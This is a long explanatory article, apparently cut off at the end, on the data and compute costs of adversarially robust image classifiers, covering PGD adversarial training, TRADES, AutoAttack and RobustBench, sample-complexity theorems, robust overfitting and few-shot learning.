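# The data and compute cost of adversarially robust image classifiers, and whether few-shot learning can avoid it

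## What is a robust image classifier, and how is one trained?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. With an ordinary classifier, the change can usually be too small for a person to see. An adversarially robust classifier keeps giving the right answer despite such changes, though in practice robustness is a matter of degree and no classifier is completely robust.

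The weakness matters wherever someone gains from a wrong label, as in face recognition, malware detection or copyright filtering. The remedy that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. This takes far more images and computation than ordinary training, and a clinic or small firm with a few hundred labelled images may not have enough of either. Few-shot learning, which learns new classes from a handful of labelled images each, could help such an organisation if the resulting classifier can also be made robust.

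### Budgets, accuracies and test datasets

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to them. Most research limits the change to each number separately, so with a budget of 8/255 the attacker may raise or lower all 3,072 numbers by up to 8 at once. This is an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) limit. Some work instead uses an ℓ2 limit, which caps the combined size of all the changes. Budgets of the two kinds are not directly comparable.

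Researchers try to set the budget low enough that a picture's original label stays correct after every permitted change, but it is easy to set it too high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

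Four datasets recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship. The usual budget is 8/255.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images at the same size, but spread over 100 classes, which leaves 500 per class. The usual budget is again 8/255.
- MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. It is much the easiest of the four, and the usual budget is a generous 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.
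- ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual budget is 4/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change the budget permits. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly in general. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that for the usual kinds of budget the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no change within the budget causes an error. It is a lower bound and is often very loose.

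A robust accuracy can therefore be interpreted only with the attack and budget used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with several attacks at a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The budget matters at least as much. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that another group had published as a defence. Under the paper's set of attacks, the classifier kept 48.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255.

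### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make a quantity called the loss small on average. The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training keeps this scheme and puts an attacker inside it. Mądry and colleagues stated the objective for the whole population of images that a classifier might meet. Nobody has access to that population, so in practice the average runs over $n$ training images:

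$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image and $y_i$ is its correct label. The attacker changes the image by $\delta_i$, which must belong to $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the budget permits. $L$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the altered image, and the maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change. The sum divided by $n$ is the average of this worst-case loss over all the training images. The goal of training is to find the weights $\theta$ that make that average as small as possible. Low worst-case loss on the training images does not guarantee low worst-case loss on new ones.

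The formula nests an attack inside a training problem, and it is not obvious that the two can be solved together. The method is to attack an image, then update the weights as though the attacked image were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions such an update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because typical neural networks are not smooth and real attacks only approximate the worst change. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily throughout training.

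They also found that adversarial training only works if the network is large enough. A robust classifier needs a more intricate boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate small boxes around the points that represent images, not just the points themselves. Very small networks that could learn MNIST from unaltered images predicted the same digit for every image after adversarial training.

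### PGD on a single pixel value

The inner maximum needs an attack, and the standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Strictly it climbs, since the attacker wants the loss to go up.) For one image $x$ with correct label $y$, each step applies this rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each value in the image, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge.

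Take one pixel value that starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. The permitted range runs from 92 to 108. Suppose that a brighter value raises the loss at every step:

| Step | Value before projection | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 110 | 108 |
| 6 | 110 | 108 |
| 7 | 110 | 108 |

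From the fifth step onwards, the projection holds the value at 108. If the gradient changed sign at the fifth step, the value would drop to 106 instead, which is inside the range, so the projection would not change it. The same rule applies to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once. The direction for each value depends on the current values of the others, so the attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The one-step attack mentioned earlier, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and uses the whole budget in a single step from 100 to 108.

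Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a step of 2 and seven steps, and they began each attack at a random point in the permitted range. If a value was originally 100 and the attack began at 97, five upward steps would take it to 107, and the projection would stop it at 108 on the sixth. To check whether the starting point mattered, they attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starts. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom find an image with a much higher loss than PGD finds, but it isn't proof, and PGD does fail badly on some other networks.

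### Why there is seldom an "adversarial dataset"

Adversarial training usually starts with an ordinary image dataset. The training program generates new adversarial versions of the images at every training step, rather than using a set of adversarial images collected in advance.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudocode for the training loop. The program reads a small batch of ordinary images (128 in the paper's experiments), adds a little random noise to each, runs PGD against the current network, and updates the weights. It then discards the altered images and reads the next batch. When an image comes up again, the weights have changed and the program runs the attack on it from the start.

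A stored collection of adversarial examples would become less effective as training changed the network, because each example is made to fit a particular network. Mądry and colleagues tested their robust CIFAR-10 network on images made against different networks. Its accuracy was 50.0% when seven-step PGD targeted the network itself, 64.2% when the same attack targeted a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the images were made against an ordinarily trained version. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 87.3%.

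The total computation is the number of images processed times the computation for each, and robust training can increase both. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues made 100 passes through the 50,000 training images, with ten attack steps per image on each pass. That comes to 5 million attacks and 50 million attack steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training step with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. If robustness also required ten times as many images, each seen as often as before, training would take ninety times as much computation. Bartoldson's team trained their best network on 300 million images made by a generative model, and the training program had to attack every one of them.

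### The TRADES loss

The objective above trains only on attacked images, which tends to cost clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES that keeps the two aims apart and puts a dial between them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of training choices, gives it in its simplest modern form:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

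Here $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the network's predicted probabilities for the unaltered image and the attacked version. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is low when the network gives the correct label of the unaltered image a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they agree, so this term penalises a network whose predictions change under attack. The number β sets the weight of the KL term. The KL term does not use the label $y$, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

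Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network at several values of β and attacked each version with twenty-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The network had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Raising β from 1 to 5 therefore increased robust accuracy by about six points and reduced clean accuracy by more than five. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy barely changed over the same range of β, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the task is easier.

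They also built a toy case in which the conflict is unavoidable. Points lie along a line, and the correct label alternates in stripes exactly as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but an attacker can make it wrong every time by pushing each point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example shows that accuracy on unaltered inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack, but not how much of the trade-off on real images is unavoidable.

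### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years, researchers tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves, and they often overestimated robustness. Some networks withstand PGD without being robust. For example, if a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero numerically, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the output scores of one such CIFAR-10 network by a constant. This changed none of its decisions, but PGD then found adversarial examples it had missed.

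AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes, using only the classifier's scores and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail to make the classifier mislabel it.

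Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and another's fell from 31.4% to zero.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, uses this test for a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and perturbation budgets, and provides trained models that anyone can download. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation procedure at prediction time, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, and lists them when they show lower accuracy than AutoAttack does.

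Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on the leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024, with the best ordinary classifiers on the same datasets:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
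| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The last column somewhat overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models often use better network designs. When Bunzel matched each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap in clean accuracy shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6.

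### Few-shot learning

All of these models learned from tens of thousands of images or more. In few-shot learning, the classifier gets only a handful of labelled images for each new class. The number of images per class is called the shot, so 5-shot learning uses five per class. In each task, the classifier learns from labelled support images and is then tested on query images from the same classes. A 5-shot task with five classes therefore has 25 support images.

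Because 25 images are too few to train an image classifier from scratch, few-shot methods start from a backbone, a pre-trained part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, and fit a small classifier on top. One common way to prepare the backbone is meta-learning, which trains the network on thousands of small tasks drawn from a large dataset. For each task, the training program adapts the network to the support images, measures its errors on the query images, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation goes better. Few-shot learning therefore still depends on a large dataset, but uses it at an earlier stage, which someone else may have paid for.

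Two common tests, Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, consist of small tasks of this kind drawn from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) found that on both tests, ordinary 5-shot learners with clean accuracies of 70% to 84% had a robust accuracy of zero under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

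## Why does a robust classifier need more examples than an ordinary one?

A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training images and still fail when new images are attacked. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was large enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly under PGD at 8/255. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, the same procedure gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, close to the figure for the training images.

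When a classifier does well on its training data but badly on new data, the usual remedy is more training data. The number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy is called the sample complexity. Schmidt and colleagues compared the sample complexity of ordinary and robust classification in two artificial problems simple enough for exact proofs.

### The Gaussian model

In the first problem, an "image" is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The average image of class +1 is a fixed list $\theta$, and the average image of class −1 is $-\theta$. An example with label $y$ is the average for its class plus noise:

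$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $g$ is random noise, independent in each coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The coordinates of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, but the noise can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The example multiplied by its label, $w = yx$, serves as a template. The classifier labels a new image +1 if the image's dot product with the template is positive.

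Suppose that $d$ is 3,072, as in a CIFAR image, that each coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and that $\sigma$ is 3.7. Noise gives about 39% of the template's coordinates the wrong sign, but these errors are random and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the 3,072 products. For a new image of class +1, the total averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 820, so it is negative only about once in 10,000 times. Schmidt and colleagues prove more generally that, with high probability, a template made from one example has at least 99% clean accuracy, provided the noise stays below their limit.

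If an attacker can change each coordinate of the new image by up to ε, the best attack shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of the template's value there. This lowers the total by ε times the sum of the template's absolute values, which are large, about 3.08 on average, because the template is mostly noise. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can take about 2,360 off an average total of 3,072, and the classifier is wrong about 19% of the time. Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 53. The template's errors cancel on unaltered images, but the attacker chooses changes that make their effects add up.

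Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the template. With ten examples, the absolute values of its entries average 1.26, the same attack lowers the score by about 970, and the classifier almost never makes a mistake. In general, Schmidt and colleagues show that the averaged template reaches 99% robust accuracy with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, for attack budgets $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25. For budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough.

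A cleverer method than averaging might need fewer examples, but their main theorem shows that it could not save much. The theorem draws the coordinates of $\theta$ at random from a standard normal distribution and sets the noise to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Any training method at all then has an expected robust error of almost one half if the number of examples $n$ satisfies

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

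where $c$ is a constant. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer also has an error of one half. Up to the factor of $\log d$, then, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are both necessary and sufficient.

In the proof, the best estimate of $\theta$ after $n$ examples is a list of numbers $\bar z$, with uncertainty spread evenly around it. Given only the training data, a new image of class +1 therefore follows a distribution centred on $\bar z$, and a new image of class −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred on $-\bar z$. If the attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1, both distributions move to the origin and coincide, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

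The attacker can do this whenever no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than ε. When $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, a typical coordinate of $\bar z$ has a size of about $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, and the largest of $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. The attack therefore works as long as

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log d}\ \le\ \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\log d}.$$

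Since $\sigma^2$ is a constant times $\sqrt{d}$, this is the bound in the theorem. The attacker needs to know the training data but not the classifier, and makes the same change to every image in a class.

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, seven times as large. These figures are not numbers of images, because Schmidt and colleagues leave the constants unspecified and $\sqrt{d}$ is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. In the worked example above, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is only 3.5.

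A photograph stored at a higher resolution does not necessarily need seven times as many examples. The model gives every coordinate independent noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical. *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which another group enlarged MNIST images until they had as many values as CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were still more robust than classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

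### The Bernoulli model

Schmidt and colleagues' second problem shows that the need for extra examples can disappear when the data change. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white image. The two classes have patterns with opposite values at every pixel, and each pixel of an example matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. If each of 3,072 pixels matches 63% of the time, one example is again enough for an accurate classifier.

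A linear classifier, such as the template method, still needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when the perturbation budget is close to the excess over one half (0.13 in this case). If the budget is more than three times that excess, no linear classifier is robust, however many examples it learns from.

But the problem goes away if the classifier first rounds every positive pixel value to +1 and every negative one to −1. An attacker with a budget of 0.9 can lower a pixel from 1 to 0.1, but rounding restores it to 1. With this thresholding, one example is enough for at least 99% robust accuracy at any budget below 1.

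Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on real images. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer at the start of the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. At a budget of 0.1, the layer brought the network close to the best results at the time, with no other change to the network or the training. On CIFAR-10, a similar layer made no significant difference, as expected, because colour photographs are full of intermediate values. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

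The amount of extra data needed also depends on the size of the budget. Xiong and colleagues report a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for linear classifiers on data whose classes do not overlap. The extra data needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the budget is similar to the distance between the classes, but no extra data is needed when the budget is much smaller.

### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

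Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the requirement can also grow exponentially, which is much faster than the square root of $d$. For any size of training set, they construct a family of two-class problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple method finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but every training method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

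For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10, the construction needs only 23 coordinates. (For $n$ examples, it needs $\log_2 n$, rounded up, plus 7.) The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which allows $2^{22}$ = 4,194,304 combinations. A table assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every combination, and each way of filling in the table gives one problem in the family. The 23rd coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ, say 0.001.

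An ordinary classifier only has to read the sign of the 23rd coordinate, and it is always right without any training. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It rounds each of the first 22 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in the table, so no change smaller than 1 can affect its answer.

The difficulty is that nobody hands the learner the table. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the 23rd coordinate to zero, after which only the first 22 carry any information about the label. The training examples reveal at most 50,000 of the 4,194,304 entries in the table, or about 1.2%. Averaged over all possible tables, the other entries are independent coin flips, and knowing some of them gives no clue to the rest. Even a classifier that remembers every training example perfectly therefore has an average robust accuracy of at most

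$$0.012 \times 100\% + 0.988 \times 50\% \approx 50.6\%.$$

Each further coordinate doubles the size of the table, and so doubles the number of examples needed to learn a given share of it.

Unlike images labelled by a random table, real images that look similar usually show the same kind of object, which is why learning works. The theorem shows only that an accurate classifier may be easy to learn even when a robust one exists but cannot be learned from the available data.

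Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the number of examples needed. If some classifier is robust at a given ℓ∞ budget, a number of examples exponential in $d$ is enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at half that budget by copying the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their formula gives a number with about 3,700 digits, so the guarantee has no practical use for images. Any feasible method has to exploit some regularity in the images.

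### Faint but useful patterns in CIFAR-10

The construction depends on a faint feature that reveals the label and strong features that are hard to learn from. Prach and Lampert looked for similar features in CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of 3,072 fixed patterns, or components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Components with very low variance are faint, so a small change to an image can erase or reverse them.

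The researchers kept only some of the components, turned the result back into images, and trained an ordinary network on them:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 513 to 3,072 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |
| 1 to 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | about 74% | 86% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, from patterns that account for about a fiftieth of the variance. The 16 strongest patterns are much less useful for classifying new images. Networks can fit the training images using those 16 alone. On the training images, one robust network reached 97% certified accuracy and an ordinary network reached over 99% accuracy, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 43% on new images.

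The last row of the table is the closest match to the theorem, because its images combine the strongest and faintest components and leave out those in between. An ordinary network still learned well from these images. A robust network reached only 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, compared with 61.7% for a similar network trained on complete images.

This is good evidence that ordinary classifiers can use information that robust classifiers can't. It doesn't show how many images a robust classifier needs to make up for the loss. Measuring that requires experiments that vary the size of the training set. In Prach and Lampert's own tests, certified accuracy rose steadily with more images.

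### A worst-case result with no extra cost

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that robustness raises the number of examples needed for two-class problems in the worst case by at most a constant factor. This seems at first to contradict all of the above. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, also studies how many examples robust learning needs in the worst case.

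The result uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set makes no errors under attack, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error rate, the same formula as in ordinary learning.

The two kinds of result are compatible because "worst-case" here means the most difficult data distribution. In the No Free Robustness construction, the set of possible table-based classifiers has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million, so on a difficult distribution an ordinary learner would also need millions of examples. In the construction itself, an ordinary learner needs far fewer because it can use the 23rd coordinate, which doesn't help a robust learner. In the Gaussian model, linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions have a VC dimension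 of 3,072, so the worst-case formula allows far more examples than $\sqrt{d}$. Robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning in these models because ordinary learning needs unusually few. CIFAR-10 seems to be similar, since an ordinary network can learn so much from faint patterns.

The theorem also does not cover adversarial training as people practise it. In its idealised form, adversarial training chooses the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that this can fail even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Their method instead trains a robust classifier on every subset of the examples and takes a majority vote. This is infeasible with 50,000 images, but they suggest that the idea might lead to better practical methods.

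A weaker robustness requirement can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a set of classifiers for which the ordinary number of examples is enough if the classifier only has to withstand most of the permitted changes. That fits the worked example above, in which random changes barely moved the total. But meeting this requirement offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the changes that still fool the classifier.

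### Is a shortage of data the real problem?

Researchers have proposed several other reasons why robust classification is hard. Only the claim that no classifier can be both accurate and robust clearly conflicts with the data explanation, because, if it were true, more examples could never solve the problem.

Some theorems do support this claim for particular kinds of data. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space. If the data are spread out evenly enough, almost every point lies close to any region that contains a reasonable share of the data, so almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), these theorems no longer support the claim if the images of each class occupy small regions of the space. A robust classifier may then exist if the regions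 are also far enough apart.

Human vision is the main argument that accurate and robust classification is possible. Prach and Lampert note that people recognise objects accurately and are unaffected by the small changes that fool networks. I see no reason to doubt this, but it is not a complete test, because those changes were designed to fool networks, not people.

 

A weaker claim is that current methods lose clean accuracy as they gain robustness, as TRADES does when β rises. This fits the data explanation well. Xiong and colleagues describe work by Javanmard and colleagues on linear regression with Gaussian data, in which the trade-off weakens as the number of examples per dimension grows. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from having too few examples.

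**Model size.** *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) argues that robust networks have to be very large. A model needs roughly $n$ parameters to fit $n$ training examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke prove that it needs about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. For CIFAR-10, $n \times d$ is about 154 million, though the unknown constants make this a rough guide at best. The proof also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration property described above.

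The law concerns how well a model fits its training data, and a smooth fit does not guarantee correct answers on new images. Bubeck and Sellke left the link between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects them for arbitrary data distributions, but its lower limit on how steeply the output must vary grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 1.004, so the limit is almost uninformative for images.

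Prach and Lampert found that network size does not currently limit robust performance on CIFAR-10. Their networks could fit the training images robustly, in one case with near-perfect certified accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. They still expect larger networks to help once there is much more data. Robustness can therefore require both more examples and more parameters, and under Bubeck and Sellke's law, ten times as many examples require ten times as many parameters.

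**Computational hardness.** The training data might contain enough information to determine a robust classifier that no algorithm could find in a reasonable time. Prach and Lampert note that proofs of such hardness often resemble their own construction, with a faint feature that gives away the label and a rule that is hard to learn from the strong features. Unlike in their construction, enough examples would in principle determine the rule. A problem can be computationally hard and also lack data, and one that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential computation to process them. But computational hardness cannot explain the need for more examples in the Gaussian model, where the learner only has to take an average.

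In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the network classifies the image as, for example, a cat with that level of confidence. They then estimate how many independent directions the resulting images vary in.

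The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real images of a single class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast number of images that look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in so many directions passes close to every image, so a small change to any image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for real images by the same measure.

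The correlation is striking, but it does not show that high dimension causes the weakness. The team also found that random noise lies closer to the higher-dimensional sets, but this finding is less independent than it looks because every search starts from random noise. If a network becomes confident after a short search, the sampled images are still mostly noise and vary in nearly every direction. The team's simplified geometric model does not establish causation either. In that model, the squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set gains dimensions. That is still far more than the squared distance of about 3 that an attacker covers by using the whole budget of 8/255 on every pixel value.

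This account is compatible with the data explanation, because it describes what is wrong with a non-robust network, not how many examples it takes to train a robust one. Salvatore and colleagues themselves suggest that extra generated images help by bringing the network's perceptual manifold closer to the real data.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves that extra examples sometimes make a robustly trained model worse on unaltered test data. With a weak attacker, more data always lowers the test loss. With one of medium strength, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows. With a strong attacker, more data raises the loss, except perhaps when the training set is very small.

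A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If the attacker can change a feature by more than its average value for a class, the attacker can reverse the feature, so the best robust classifier ignores it. With only a few examples, the estimate of that average is noisy, and training may keep the feature by mistake, usually with the correct sign, which improves accuracy on unaltered data. With more examples, the estimate becomes more precise and training drops the feature.

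This means more data may not improve clean accuracy when the budget is large compared with the differences between classes. The result does not contradict the bounds of Schmidt and colleagues, which concern accuracy under attack and budgets well below the typical size of the class averages.

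## How much do more images help, and where do they come from?

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. They based this on the wide gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Later experiments largely support their suggestion, but part of the gap had another cause that is easy to remove.

### Robust overfitting

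People usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images seldom falls, even after the network has memorised its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. After 100 passes through the data, they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and robust test accuracy soon reached 56.8%. Further training kept lowering the loss on attacked training images, but robust test accuracy fell to 48.6%.

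Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. They found it on all four datasets they tried, including SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% |
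| ImageNet | 4/255, ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The fall was steepest on ImageNet, which has the most training images of the four, so a large dataset does not prevent robust overfitting by itself. (It also has far more classes, which leaves about 1,300 images for each, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.)

The simplest remedy is early stopping. The training program regularly measures robust accuracy on held-out images and keeps the weights that scored best. Its success cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while TRADES, which had seemed a large advance on plain PGD training, reached 56.6% under the same attack. The TRADES result also came from weights saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

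Their best figures slightly overstate performance, because they selected the weights that did best on the test images. An organisation using early stopping would have to set aside some of its own labelled images to choose the weights, which is a substantial loss if it has only a few hundred.

Rice and colleagues also tried common ways to reduce overfitting. They changed the size of the network, penalised large weights, masked patches of the training images, and blended pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the only partial exception. Accuracy then varied wildly from one pass through the training data to the next, but at some points it was higher than with early stopping alone.

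### Varying the size of the training set

Researchers can measure the effect of more data directly by training on part of a dataset and seeing how much worse the result is. Schmidt and colleagues did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose full version has more than 600,000 training images. They drew subsets of increasing size, each containing the one before, and trained networks on them against attackers with different budgets. They then tested every network with twenty-step PGD and recorded the best accuracy for each combination of training-set size and test budget. Using the best accuracy made them less likely to mistake the effect of a poor choice of network or training budget for a shortage of data.

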